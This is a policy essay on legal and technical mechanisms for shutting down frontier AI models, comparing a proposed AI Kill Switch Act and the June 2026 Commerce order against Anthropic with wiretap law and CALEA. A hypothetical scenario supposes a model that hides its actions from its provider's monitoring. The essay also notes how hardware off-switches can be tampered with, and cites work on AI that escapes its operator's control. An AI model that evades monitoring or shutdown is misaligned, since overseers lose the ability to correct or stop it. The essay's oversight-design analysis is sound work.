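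The fines are up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. How much they deter depends on the company's size. The smallest covered company earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the higher fine is nearly 15 times its daily revenue. A company that earns $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and might lose less by paying the fine than by obeying. Setting the fine as a share of revenue would avoid this.

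The bill also forgives any "technical defect" that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering it. This makes sense for a fault found in a routine check. But it could also excuse a company whose off switch fails during an emergency, if the company repairs the switch within 30 days. The exception should not apply to a failure to carry out an order.

### California's proposals

California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement first, in SB 1047 (2024), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Before starting training, developers of very large models would have had to build in the ability to carry out a prompt "full shutdown." That included stopping training, whereas the federal bill is mainly about models in use. The duty covered only models and copies under the developer's control, so developers would not have had to recall weights that others had already downloaded. Operators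 of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to stop their customers' work.

Two years later, Newsom took up the idea again, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reported that his executive order of 18 September 2026 asked experts to consider a shutoff but did not require one. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the four advisers he named five days later.

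*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the recommendations, which came on 18 November and are not law. Companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Requiring verified procedures would improve on the federal bill, which provides for an audit after the company has carried out an order but does not require anyone to test the shutdown beforehand.

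If California ordered a provider to throttle or shut down a model, the provider could try to block users in the state, but that would not stop an account in Ohio from attacking a California water company. Shutting down the model everywhere would deal with the attack but also cut off users in the other 49 states.

### Choosing the layer

The right place to act depends on where the fault is. If one customer is misusing a model that otherwise works properly, suspending that customer's account may be enough. If the model itself is behaving dangerously, every running copy is suspect, and suspending one account leaves the model running for everyone else.

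The speeds in this table are estimates for companies that have prepared and practised.

| Layer | How fast it acts | Lawful use it stops | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Seconds to minutes | Other people who share the account | New accounts that the same person opens; a fault in the model |
| Model | Minutes | Everyone who uses that model | Weights that others have downloaded or stolen |
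| Data centre | Minutes to hours | Every customer and model on those machines | Copies in other data centres, in other countries or on private hardware |
| Chip | Up to the time left on the chip's licence | Everything the chip runs | Chips without the function; chips whose owners have disabled it |

One account can serve many people. The letting agency's account carries questions from all its tenants, so suspending it over one abusive tenant would cut off the others. The agency could prevent this by sending the model provider a separate code for each tenant, without names, so that the provider could block only the abusive one.

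When a company shuts down a model, any program that its agents have started on somebody else's computer will keep running. The company therefore needs records of what its agents have launched and where, and a way to cancel the passwords and access keys they were using.

Compute providers can already suspend accounts, restrict a customer's chips or refuse to run a particular model, and Ansari rates this as ready to use. But customers can move their work abroad, and providers can't control machines that a company owns itself. Cutting power to one data centre may not stop a dangerous model, because large services often move traffic automatically when a site fails. The model could resume elsewhere while unrelated customers at the first site stayed offline. An order to a compute provider should therefore name the customer and the model rather than a data centre.

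Ansari notes that nobody can recall or patch a model's weights once they are public, so no layer offers a dependable way to stop the model after that. The decision to publish is therefore the last good chance to prevent misuse, and a law that only required the developer to have an off switch would create a false sense of security.

Models can also be trained without a central site that could be switched off. Ansari cites work in which start-ups trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) across continents over ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether this method can keep up with the most advanced models.

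### Off-switches in chips

O'Gara and colleagues proposed licensed chips for machines that no cooperative company controls. In the most detailed design that Ansari describes, the small security circuits that could count a chip's operations would also act as its off-switch. An authority would renew their allowance by issuing a signed digital licence. If no licence arrived, the circuits would block logic that the chip needs to work properly.

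A milder version would cut an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance. A training run that should take three months would then take 25 years, but the owner could still use the chip for small jobs. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock. Other designs would disable a chip that could not prove its location, or destroy part of a chip if someone tried to open it.

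Such a switch stops a chip by not renewing its licence, so its speed depends on how long each licence lasts. With monthly licences, a chip could run for weeks after the authority decided to stop it. Hourly licences would allow a much faster shutdown, but a fault in the licensing service could then shut down chips used by hospitals and banks within an hour. Suspending an account does not involve this trade-off.

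Ansari calls enforcement built into hardware "largely theoretical", for several reasons. Nobody has built a working prototype of the off-switch. The owner has physical access to the chip and plenty of time to tamper with it, and the protections in today's AI chips were not designed to withstand that. The proposed circuits have only about 40,000 transistors each, and Ansari doubts that this leaves enough room for defences against physical attack. A hostile state could also corrupt the design or manufacture of the chips, which would affect a whole production run. Even if engineers solved these problems, the new chips would take years to replace the old ones.

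Ansari suggests aiming for chips that show evidence of tampering, because perfect protection is unrealistic. Such evidence would help inspectors check compliance with a treaty. It is much less useful in an emergency, when the authority needs the chip to stop, because it only shows afterward that someone broke the switch.

The political objection may be harder to overcome. A few countries, above all the United States, would be able to disable computers in all the others. Some proposals would require several governments to agree first, but nobody has worked out the details. Foreign governments are already suspicious. In July 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" in US technology, according to a Reuters report cited in Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

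A statute that needs to work in the next few years should therefore put its shutdown duty on model providers, with compute providers as a backup. Chip switches could eventually help against smuggled hardware or secret large-scale training, but they are poorly suited to dealing with one abusive customer on a shared chip.

### One model, three customers

Suppose three customers use the same hosted model. A hospital uses it to summarise patients' notes for emergency doctors. A bank uses it to review suspicious card payments, and its security team uses it to look for weaknesses in the bank's own systems. The third customer claims to be a marketing firm but is using an AI agent to break into online shops.

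| Response | Misused account | Bank | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the account | Off | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Block searches for security weaknesses | Attack stops | Security team loses the model; payment reviews continue | Unaffected |
| Slow the whole model to a tenth of its speed | Attack continues slowly | Payments wait for review | Summaries arrive late |
| Move everyone to an earlier version | Attack continues if that version can do it | Works, but may make different mistakes | Works, but may make different mistakes |
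| Stop inference | Off | Off | Off |
| Shut down the data centre | Off, unless traffic moves elsewhere | Off, unless traffic moves elsewhere | Off, unless traffic moves elsewhere |

Suspending the account is the best first response. If the attacker returns through new accounts, the provider could block the pattern of use but exempt customers whose identity and purpose it has checked, such as the bank's security team.

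Throttling the whole model is a bad choice here, though it looks moderate. A summary that normally takes 20 seconds would take more than three minutes, a serious delay for a doctor with a patient waiting. The attack would take ten hours instead of one, but the attacker may be happy to leave it running overnight. Throttling works much better on a single account.

Now suppose the model itself is at fault and has begun hiding its actions from the provider's monitoring. The hospital has done nothing wrong, but it can no longer trust the model's summaries, and exempting it from the shutdown would be dangerous. The shutdown has to apply to everyone, so the law should focus on helping users cope with losing the model.

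TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the bill raises concerns about business continuity. The bill does little to address them, and a drafter should ask for more. It requires the company to notify users only "to the extent practicable" after an order, and it requires the Secretary only to consider backups.

Advance notice should depend on the danger. If waiting ten minutes is safe, the hospital should get ten minutes' notice so that staff can save the summaries they need. The misused account should get no warning. Every notice should state which functions will stop, when, for how long if known, and what the customer can use instead. An email to the hospital's purchasing department is not enough, so the provider should have an emergency telephone number for each critical customer. It should also send an automatic signal that the hospital's software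 can recognise, so that doctors see a clear message instead of an endless loading screen.

Many hospitals will buy the service from a software supplier, and the model provider may not know that these hospitals use its model. The supplier should have to pass the notice on to them immediately and tell the provider in advance which of its customers run critical services. A provider can spare or prioritise only the customers it can identify, as Anthropic found when it received the June order.

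The provider should keep an earlier version of the model ready as a fallback, with enough computing power to serve its critical customers, unless that version has the same fault. The hospital should test this version on its own notes beforehand, since an older model might omit an allergy that the newer one would include. A second supplier helps only if its product runs on a different model, and the hospital may have to ask to find out.

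Both customers should also be able to work without any AI for a set period, perhaps 24 hours, and should practise doing so. The hospital needs enough staff to read the notes. The bank has to decide in advance whether to hold all suspicious payments until a person can review them or let the smaller ones through.

The bill sets no end date for a shutdown order and no procedure for restarting the model. An order should state what the provider must show before service can resume, and allow a gradual return. The hospital could then start receiving summaries again, with a doctor checking each one, before the provider reopened the model to everyone else.

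## Deciding who may order the capability used

Only someone with the authority to do so may order a model stopped or let it restart. American wiretap law gives no one person that authority over a tap. A prosecutor, a judge and a carrier employee normally have to act in turn, under CALEA and the separate statutes that authorise surveillance.

### What has to happen before a tap starts

The standard for intercepting content is stricter than for an ordinary search warrant. Under the 1968 wiretap statute, a judge must find probable cause to believe that someone is committing one of the crimes the statute lists and that the tap will pick up conversations about it. The judge must also find that ordinary investigation has failed, or would probably fail or be too dangerous. An order lasts up to 30 days, and officers who want more time have to apply again.

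Probable cause keeps police from tapping a phone just to see what turns up. The rule about ordinary investigation keeps them from using a tap just because it is easier than following a suspect. The time limit ends a tap that has produced nothing, unless officers persuade the judge to continue it. In federal cases, the Justice Department must first approve the request, which keeps an overeager local office from going straight to a friendly judge.

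A pen register order requires much less. A government lawyer certifies that the information is likely to be relevant to a criminal investigation, and if the paperwork is in order, the judge must grant the request without weighing the evidence. The order can last up to 60 days. This check stops an officer who has no investigation and puts a lawyer's signature on record, but it does little to stop a lawyer who interprets relevance broadly.

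Under CALEA, a tap at a carrier's switch can start only with lawful authority and "the affirmative intervention of an individual officer or employee of the carrier", so the agency cannot turn it on from its own office. The employee cannot tell whether the judge was right to sign the order, but can notice if the order is missing, has expired or names a different number. The judge never sees the switch and would not find out if an agency quietly tapped a second phone.

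Judicial approval may be a weaker check than it looks. In most years American judges turn down only a handful of wiretap applications. This could mean that judges approve applications with little scrutiny, as critics argue, or that prosecutors drop weak applications before a judge sees them. Nobody can tell which from the totals.

The strict standard also applies only to communications that an agency intercepts as they happen. For stored messages, police generally need just an ordinary search warrant, which does not require them to try other methods first. An AI provider's logs are stored records, so a logging duty could let investigators read a month of someone's chatbot conversations under a lower standard than they would need to meet to listen to a month of that person's calls. A drafter who thinks the two are equally private should write the wiretap standard into the AI law.

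### The order of 12 June 2026

The Commerce Department issued its order against Anthropic without involving a judge or another department. It relied on export-control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular export now requires a licence. BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the June letter. One lets BIS put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when a product might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and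 Russia.

In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees and people living in the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, and it applied "until further notice". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times reposted as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

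Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so within hours it turned both models off for everyone. The Next Web (2026) reported that on 23 June an American customer, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. Legion had used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada.

A second letter from Lutnick on 26 June let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models the next day, 19 days after the order, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). GovConWire reports that Anthropic made four commitments to the government, including access to its models before release. In a post that CyberScoop quotes, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the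 company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. No statute requires a company to get the Commerce Department's approval before releasing a model.

### A power without a standard

The letter gave no reasons, so the government's case comes from what officials and their allies said afterwards. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, said that a partner trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and obtain help that could make a cyberweapon work. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and issued the order as a last resort after Anthropic refused. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026).

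Anthropic disputed the facts in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said that the demonstration had found only minor, already known vulnerabilities that other companies' models could also find, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. Even if Sacks was right about the danger, the letter contained no findings for a court or Congress to test.

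Rozenshtein mainly criticizes the government for having plausible legal authority but no standard for using it. Export-control law has no test for how dangerous an AI model must be before officials may cut off access, or for what a company must do to restore it. Rozenshtein calls this a "standardless export letter" and argues that if the government wants to cut off and restore access to models, Congress has to set the standards and the procedure. Anthropic agreed with much of this, saying the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

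The legal authority for the order looked weaker after Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, the day after Rozenshtein's article appeared. The Harvard Law Review online essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the military-intelligence rule concerns a defined set of countries, whereas the order covered foreigners from every country. It was also unclear whether anyone had exported anything, since a user who sends a prompt receives an answer but not the model. Mayer Brown notes that BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

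The Commerce Department could argue that access can amount to export because of distillation, in which a rival trains a copy of a model on its answers to an enormous number of questions. The Harvard essay compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from the finished software. Engineers can sometimes do that, but the export rules do not treat showing a foreigner the finished software as handing over the source code. Distillation would in any case justify a limit on bulk use more easily than a ban on use by one lawyer in Toronto.

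The order also went through fewer checks than an ordinary export licence. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review licence applications, but Kessler told the committee that an "is informed" letter does not need their formal approval, and this one had no interagency review.

Officials can benefit from a power like this even when they do not use it. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for companies to share models with the government before release. Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow it. In October the Pentagon's Emil Michael said export controls could keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Neither remark proves that the June order was a bargaining tactic. But an official who can cut off a company's main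 product without meeting any standard is well placed to obtain concessions that no law requires. A statute should limit the grounds for an order partly to prevent this.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would change

Lisa Klaassen and Frazier wrote in October 2026 that who activates an AI kill switch, what it shuts off and when that is justified "remain dangerously unclear". On these three questions, the AI Kill Switch Act would improve on the June order but still fall short of wiretap law.

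| | Wiretap for content | Order of 12 June 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A judge, on a prosecutor's application | The Commerce Secretary | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials |
| What the order reaches | One target's communications | Two models, for all foreign nationals (in practice, for everyone) | Anything from one account to the whole system, in proportion to the incident |
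| When it is justified | Probable cause, and other methods have failed or would fail | No published standard | After a "covered incident" has occurred |
| When a court looks at it | Before the tap starts | If someone sues | If the company petitions within 60 days |

The Act would define more clearly what an official may shut off and when, but it would change less about who decides. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but could go ahead even if both objected. All three work for the same president, who can dismiss any of them.

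Court review would come late. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order and must obey it in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision. The order has no end date either, so a model could stay off for months while the case is pending.

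Wiretap law also has a 48-hour deadline, but it applies to the government. In certain emergencies, such as an immediate danger to someone's life, a designated official can order a tap without a judge's approval. The government must then apply for a court order within 48 hours. If the judge refuses, the tap has to stop and the law treats the recordings as illegally obtained. Under the Kill Switch Act, the government would have to justify a shutdown to a judge only if the company sued.

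A company may have good reasons not to sue a government it needs to negotiate with. In June, Anthropic worked to restore access through talks, while a customer brought the lawsuit. Under the bill, only the company that received the order may petition the appeals court. A hospital that had lost its summaries of patients' notes could not, but a drafter could extend the right to customers who can show serious harm.

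Later review can still correct a bad decision. In a separate dispute, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Judge Rita Lin struck that down on 27 August 2026, writing that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She was able to examine the government's file of justifications, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes as "slim". But the final judgment came six months after the government began its campaign on 27 February. An AI statute should require officials to write down their reasons when they issue an order, so that a judge can compare those reasons with the evidence.

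The bill also leaves the export-control route open. The June order would probably have failed the bill's test because, although someone had shown a way past Fable's safeguards, no one had publicly reported a disaster, a loss of control or any other covered incident. An administration that could not meet the test could send another export-control letter instead. Congress faced a similar problem with wiretaps, and in 1978 it made its surveillance statutes the exclusive means of intercepting domestic communications. That clause did not stop the Bush administration from running a secret programme outside those statutes after 2001, but it gave critics and courts a definite rule to judge the programme by. An AI shutdown law should have a similar clause.

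### How the Constitution limits monitoring

A shutdown order collects no information, so the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, does little to restrain it. The amendment matters much more for logging and monitoring. Lu's analysis concerns compute providers, but most of it also applies to companies that receive prompts.

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. A company may search its customers' files for its own purposes and give the police what it finds. But if it searches mainly to help the government, it becomes a government agent, and its search has to meet the same standard as one by the police. Courts disagree about how to tell the difference. Several ask whether the government knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the company meant to help the police or serve its own purposes. Others also ask whether the government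 compelled the search.

Most of the relevant cases involve child sexual abuse material. In *United States v. Miller*, a federal appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned files for known images. Federal law required Google to report such material if it found any, but did not require it to search. Lu concludes that the Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule would have been safe for the same reason, because it covered training runs that a provider already knew about.

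This creates a problem for anyone drafting a monitoring duty. AI companies already scan conversations for abuse, and a legal requirement would make that scanning more dependable, but Google was protected because no law required it to scan. A company under such a duty could still point to its own business reasons for scanning, and another court accepted Facebook's bare statement that it had some. Lu thinks that argument would be hard to make for detailed monitoring that began only because of a new law. A drafter could instead require companies to report what their own monitoring finds and let them decide how to monitor, but a company could then avoid reporting anything by monitoring less.

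Courts also disagree about what police may do with an automatic flag. Two federal appeals courts have held that officers needed a warrant to open flagged files that no employee had viewed, while two others have allowed officers to open them without one. Having a trained person read a flagged conversation before the company reports it therefore catches false alarms and makes the report less open to legal challenge.

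The third-party doctrine largely determines what the government can demand without a warrant. Under this rule, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied it to dialled telephone numbers in 1979, and lower courts have extended it to internet addresses and the "to" and "from" lines of emails. Lu puts compute metrics in the same group because cloud companies collect them for their own business.

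In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court declined to apply the doctrine to records of where a mobile phone had been. It reasoned that these records reveal a great deal, and that people do not choose to create them and can hardly avoid carrying phones. Lu argues that encrypted data in the cloud deserves at least as much protection, because the customer has deliberately locked it and the provider cannot read it. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption is more like writing in a foreign language, which does not prevent police from translating a letter. Lu's argument seems better, because police can learn a foreign language but not someone's encryption key. The Supreme Court has not decided the question.

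Prompts to a hosted chatbot are a harder case than either, because the provider can read them. The closest precedent in Lu's survey is *United States v. Warshak*, in which an appeals court held that customers could still expect privacy in their emails even though the provider's terms allowed it to read them. Other courts have held that terms of service can remove that expectation, or that a clear warning about cooperation with police amounts to consent. Under those rulings, users' rights could depend on terms that the company can rewrite at any time and that most users have never read.

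A statute can settle who may order the capability used more reliably than court rulings can. Congress made police get a court order for a pen register even though the Constitution did not require one. It could likewise require a court order for AI prompts and metadata, whatever the courts decide about the third-party doctrine.

### Is a decryption tool speech?

Lu also considers the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people say things as well as to silence them. Courts generally let the government require companies to disclose facts that are undisputed and not too burdensome to report. A report that a customer used 10,000 chips for a month would probably qualify. A report on whether that customer's model could help with cyberattacks is closer to an opinion, and a court might be less willing to let the government require it.

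Lu argues, more ambitiously, that making a provider write decryption tools is compelled speech. Lu starts from court decisions that treated encryption code as a way of expressing ideas. A cloud company's encryption also carries out its public promises about privacy, so a company forced to undermine it would be adopting the government's view of privacy in place of its own. If courts agreed, they would uphold the law only if it were narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and a tool that could open every customer's data is not narrow. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to bypass the security on a shooter's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way, and the courts never settled the matter.

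The best reply is that a decryption tool performs a function and expresses nothing. Many courts separate expressive code from functional code, and some of the scholars Lu cites argue that a compelled backdoor can count as functional. No customer reads the program that unlocks a file. A law that requires such a program regulates how a machine works. CALEA does the same when it requires a switch to copy a call, which modern switches do by running software. If writing such software were protected speech, CALEA would be open to the same challenge, as would safety rules for the software in cars and aircraft. A company also cannot escape a law by promising its customers that it will never comply. It would still be free to tell them that the law had changed and that it objected.

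Lu answers that code can be both functional and expressive. That is true of a program that a researcher publishes to explain an idea, but much less true of a tool that a company would keep to itself. The speech claim therefore seems weaker than the reply to it, at least for such tools. Opponents of a decryption mandate would do better to rely on the security objections, which do not depend on what a court counts as speech.

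### Choosing who must approve an order

Drafters have three main ways to put a check on the official who wants to use an oversight mechanism. The times in this table are estimates.

| Arrangement | Time before anyone can act | What it prevents best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court order beforehand | Hours to days | Orders on weak or improper grounds | Too slow for some emergencies |
| Emergency order, then prompt court review | Minutes to hours | Temporary orders that become permanent | The harm from a wrongful order comes before the review |
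| Approval by two separate bodies | Hours | One official's mistake or grudge | Deadlock, or two bodies with the same boss |

Investigators should need a court order before reading people's prompts. They lose little by waiting a few hours to see last week's conversations, as long as the company preserves them. Requiring an order first would also work better for planned shutdowns than it does for wiretaps. A judge normally hears only the government's side of a wiretap application, because warning the target would defeat the purpose. A company will know about its own shutdown anyway, so its engineers can tell the judge whether a milder measure would be enough.

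The difficulty is acting quickly. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) studied how American officials might cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. They concluded that no official could lawfully do it quickly, and that if companies would not act voluntarily, the realistic option was to go to court. They also criticised current proposals for focusing on who should decide and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision.

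An emergency order lets the government act quickly, but it should expire. A statute could require the government to apply to a judge within 48 hours, as wiretap law does, and end the order on the fifth day unless the judge had confirmed it. On that timetable, the Commerce Department would have had to file its evidence against Fable by Sunday 14 June. If a judge had not approved the order by the following Wednesday, Anthropic could have turned the models back on two weeks earlier than it did.

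Requiring two bodies to approve an order helps only if the second knows something the first does not and is free to refuse. A technical evaluator is a better second body than another security department. Kessler told Congress that the government's assessments of AI models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Commerce Department. The Center could usefully review an order from Homeland Security, but hardly one from the Commerce Secretary. To avoid deadlock, the law could let one body order a mild measure, such as slowing a single account, while the other examines the evidence.

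These checks can also be combined, with more of them for orders that affect more people. A judge would approve access to prompts in advance. An official could order the suspension of one account in an emergency, subject to review within days. Shutting down a whole model would require the evaluator's agreement first and a judge's confirmation by the fifth day. In each case a company employee should carry out the order, as under CALEA. Before doing so, the employee should call the issuing office on a known number to check that the order is genuine. The employee should not be able to overrule the order, but should have a legal duty to refuse one that lacks a required approval.

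## Setting the scope and keeping it from growing

Approval rules limit individual orders, but they don't stop a law from gradually covering more companies, more data and more purposes. Between 1999 and 2006, the FCC extended CALEA to more data and more companies, although Congress had not changed the definitions that set its scope.

### More data from the same telephones

In 1992 the FBI asked for a wiretap mandate covering every provider of electronic communications. Congress rejected the proposal "out of hand", FBI director Louis Freeh later said. *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (Dempsey, Morris and colleagues, 2006), a court filing for CDT, EFF, the ACLU and others, quotes Freeh's testimony on the narrower 1994 bill. Freeh said that the bill covered only common carriers, companies that carry the general public's communications for a fee. When Senator Patrick Leahy asked whether it would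 miss some future telephone services, Freeh conceded that it left out parts of the industry. He said that they would be included in a perfect world, but he wanted a bill that Congress would support. The House and Senate reports then named internet service providers among the companies that the bill excluded.

The first expansion concerned the data that telephone companies had to supply. In its 1997 testimony to Congress, *CALEA Implementation*, CDT praised the balance that CALEA struck but accused the FBI of using the law to expand surveillance. Two years later the FCC let the industry standard keep a function that reported which radio tower a mobile phone was using. It also granted six of the nine further capabilities that the Justice Department and the FBI wanted, two of them only in part. CDT, EFF, EPIC, the ACLU and two telephone industry associations challenged the decision in court.

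In August 2000 the federal appeals court in Washington cancelled four of the new capabilities and told the FCC to reconsider them. They covered digits dialled after a call connects, people joining or leaving a conference call, the use of features such as call forwarding, and network signals such as busy tones. CALEA defines call-identifying information by a call's "origin, direction, destination, or termination", and the FCC had counted even a call-waiting tone as an origin. Writing for the court, Tatel (2000), in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission*, found that the FCC had never explained why it read the definition so broadly. When asked how the FCC had protected privacy, its lawyer mentioned "a little bit of hand wringing and worrying". The FCC had also accepted that the FBI's list would add $414 million to a $916 million bill, and called the extra cost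 "not so exorbitant" without explaining what cost it would consider exorbitant.

The court let the location requirement stand, partly because of a clause that privacy advocates had wanted. CALEA bars police from getting a subscriber's location with only a pen register order. The FCC argued, and the court agreed, that this ban would be pointless unless the call-identifying information that carriers must be able to provide otherwise included location. Drafters who bar an authority from obtaining something should add that the ban does not require any company to be able to supply it.

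The FCC (2002) reconsidered the four cancelled capabilities, decided that CALEA authorised them all and again required carriers to build them. The lawsuit had delayed the requirement and led the FCC to explain it more fully.

### From telephones to broadband

In March 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to apply CALEA to broadband and to VoIP, which carries voice calls over the internet. The FCC agreed in 2005, but only for broadband companies that run their own network facilities and for VoIP services that can exchange calls with the ordinary telephone network. It relied on a clause it had never used before, which lets it treat a company as a carrier if the company's service replaces "a substantial portion of the local telephone exchange service" and if covering the company is in the public interest.

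The FCC's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2005) explains why CALEA applies to VoIP and broadband. A service must replace a significant function of an individual subscriber's telephone service, but it doesn't have to be widely used. VoIP replaces the telephone call, and broadband replaces the telephone line once used for dial-up internet. The company must also provide switching or transmission. The FCC decided that internet routers do switching, although the word usually meant connecting telephone circuits when Congress passed CALEA in 1994. The FCC also interpreted CALEA's exemption for information services narrowly, so that it covered the storage of email but not the connection that carried it.

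This was awkward because the FCC had already classified broadband as purely an information service under a different statute, and the Supreme Court had accepted that classification. But American courts at the time had to accept a regulator's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law, even if the judges preferred another. In *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission*, Sentelle (2006), writing for two of the three judges, upheld the FCC on that basis. CALEA exempts companies only "insofar as" they provide information services, which suggested that the law could cover one part of a service and exempt another.

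Judge Harry Edwards dissented, writing that the FCC "apparently forgot to read the words of the statute". CALEA defines an information service as one that reaches its users "via telecommunications". Edwards reasoned that if the FCC could always separate out the telecommunications part and regulate it, the exemption for information services would protect nothing. He thought that the FCC could cover VoIP, which does the same job as a telephone, but that only Congress could add broadband.

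CDT, EFF, the ACLU and others asked the full court to rehear the case. The universities that had led the challenge did not join them, because the first ruling had confirmed that their private networks were exempt. Dempsey and colleagues argued that the replacement clause could extend CALEA to other services, but never to information services. They compared the law to a lunch menu that must include apples and may include other fruit, but can never include oranges. They also pointed out that the court record contained no failed attempts to intercept internet communications, but the extension stood.

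The government argued that CALEA had adapted to new technology without expanding. RCR Wireless' *CALEA rules for broadband Internet seem headed back to the FCC* quotes Commissioner Deborah Tate as saying that the FCC had to read CALEA "in a technology-neutral manner" and was not expanding its reach. Representative John Dingell, in *Statement of Congressman John D. Dingell, Ranking Member*, recalled that Congress had known digital technology was coming and had written the law flexibly. Suppose a drug dealer replaces a telephone line with VoIP and keeps the same number. If CALEA covered only the old kind of line, police would lose their guaranteed access even though the dealer was still making the same calls. As more customers switched, a fixed definition would have left CALEA covering almost nothing.

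That argument is convincing for VoIP, and even Edwards accepted much of it. It is weaker for broadband, which carries far more than the telephone calls Congress had in mind. Leahy, CALEA's main sponsor in the Senate, complained that the ruling stretched a law for "the telephone system of 1994 to cover the Internet of 2006", according to CBS News' *White House Wins Wiretap Appeal*. The Justice Department had told the FCC that companies without the capabilities CALEA requires were already compromising surveillance, but the lack of examples in the court record makes that hard to believe for broadband. Datamation reported that even FCC Commissioner Kathleen Abernathy had called the replacement argument plausible but "fraught with legal risk".

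### Britain's secret notices

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the government impose surveillance duties one company at a time. Under section 253, a minister can issue a technical capability notice, which orders a company to change its service so that agencies can use their surveillance powers on it, according to a summary quoted in *UK Forced to Admit it Served Apple with a Secret Decryption Order* (Schneier, 2026). A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, but it is kept secret from the public.

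The best-known notice concerns Apple's Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps encryption keys on users' devices. Apple cannot read the iCloud backups of people who turn it on, even under a lawful order. In early 2025 newspapers reported that the government had told Apple to keep the ability to supply this data in decrypted form. Apple withdrew the feature in Britain that February and challenged the government in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears national security cases. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, writes that the withdrawal applied to all British users, whereas Six Colors' *Finally, Apple can reveal the UK backdoor demand* (2026) mentions only new ones.

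In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. The Financial Times reported in October that Britain had issued a new order in September. The tribunal later dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. Privacy International and Liberty, two civil-liberties groups, have brought their own case.

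On 19 November 2026, three judges confirmed that Apple had received the notice, rejecting the government's argument that doing so would damage national security. They did not decide whether the notice was lawful, and its contents remain unpublished. A full hearing is likely in the first half of 2027. Two days after the ruling, users outside Britain could still turn on the feature, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

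The government says that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the police. Freeh defended CALEA in much the same way. But a requirement to maintain access can impose a large new duty. A company that must preserve all its existing access can never offer its customers stronger protection, whereas CALEA lets a carrier sell encryption without keeping a key.

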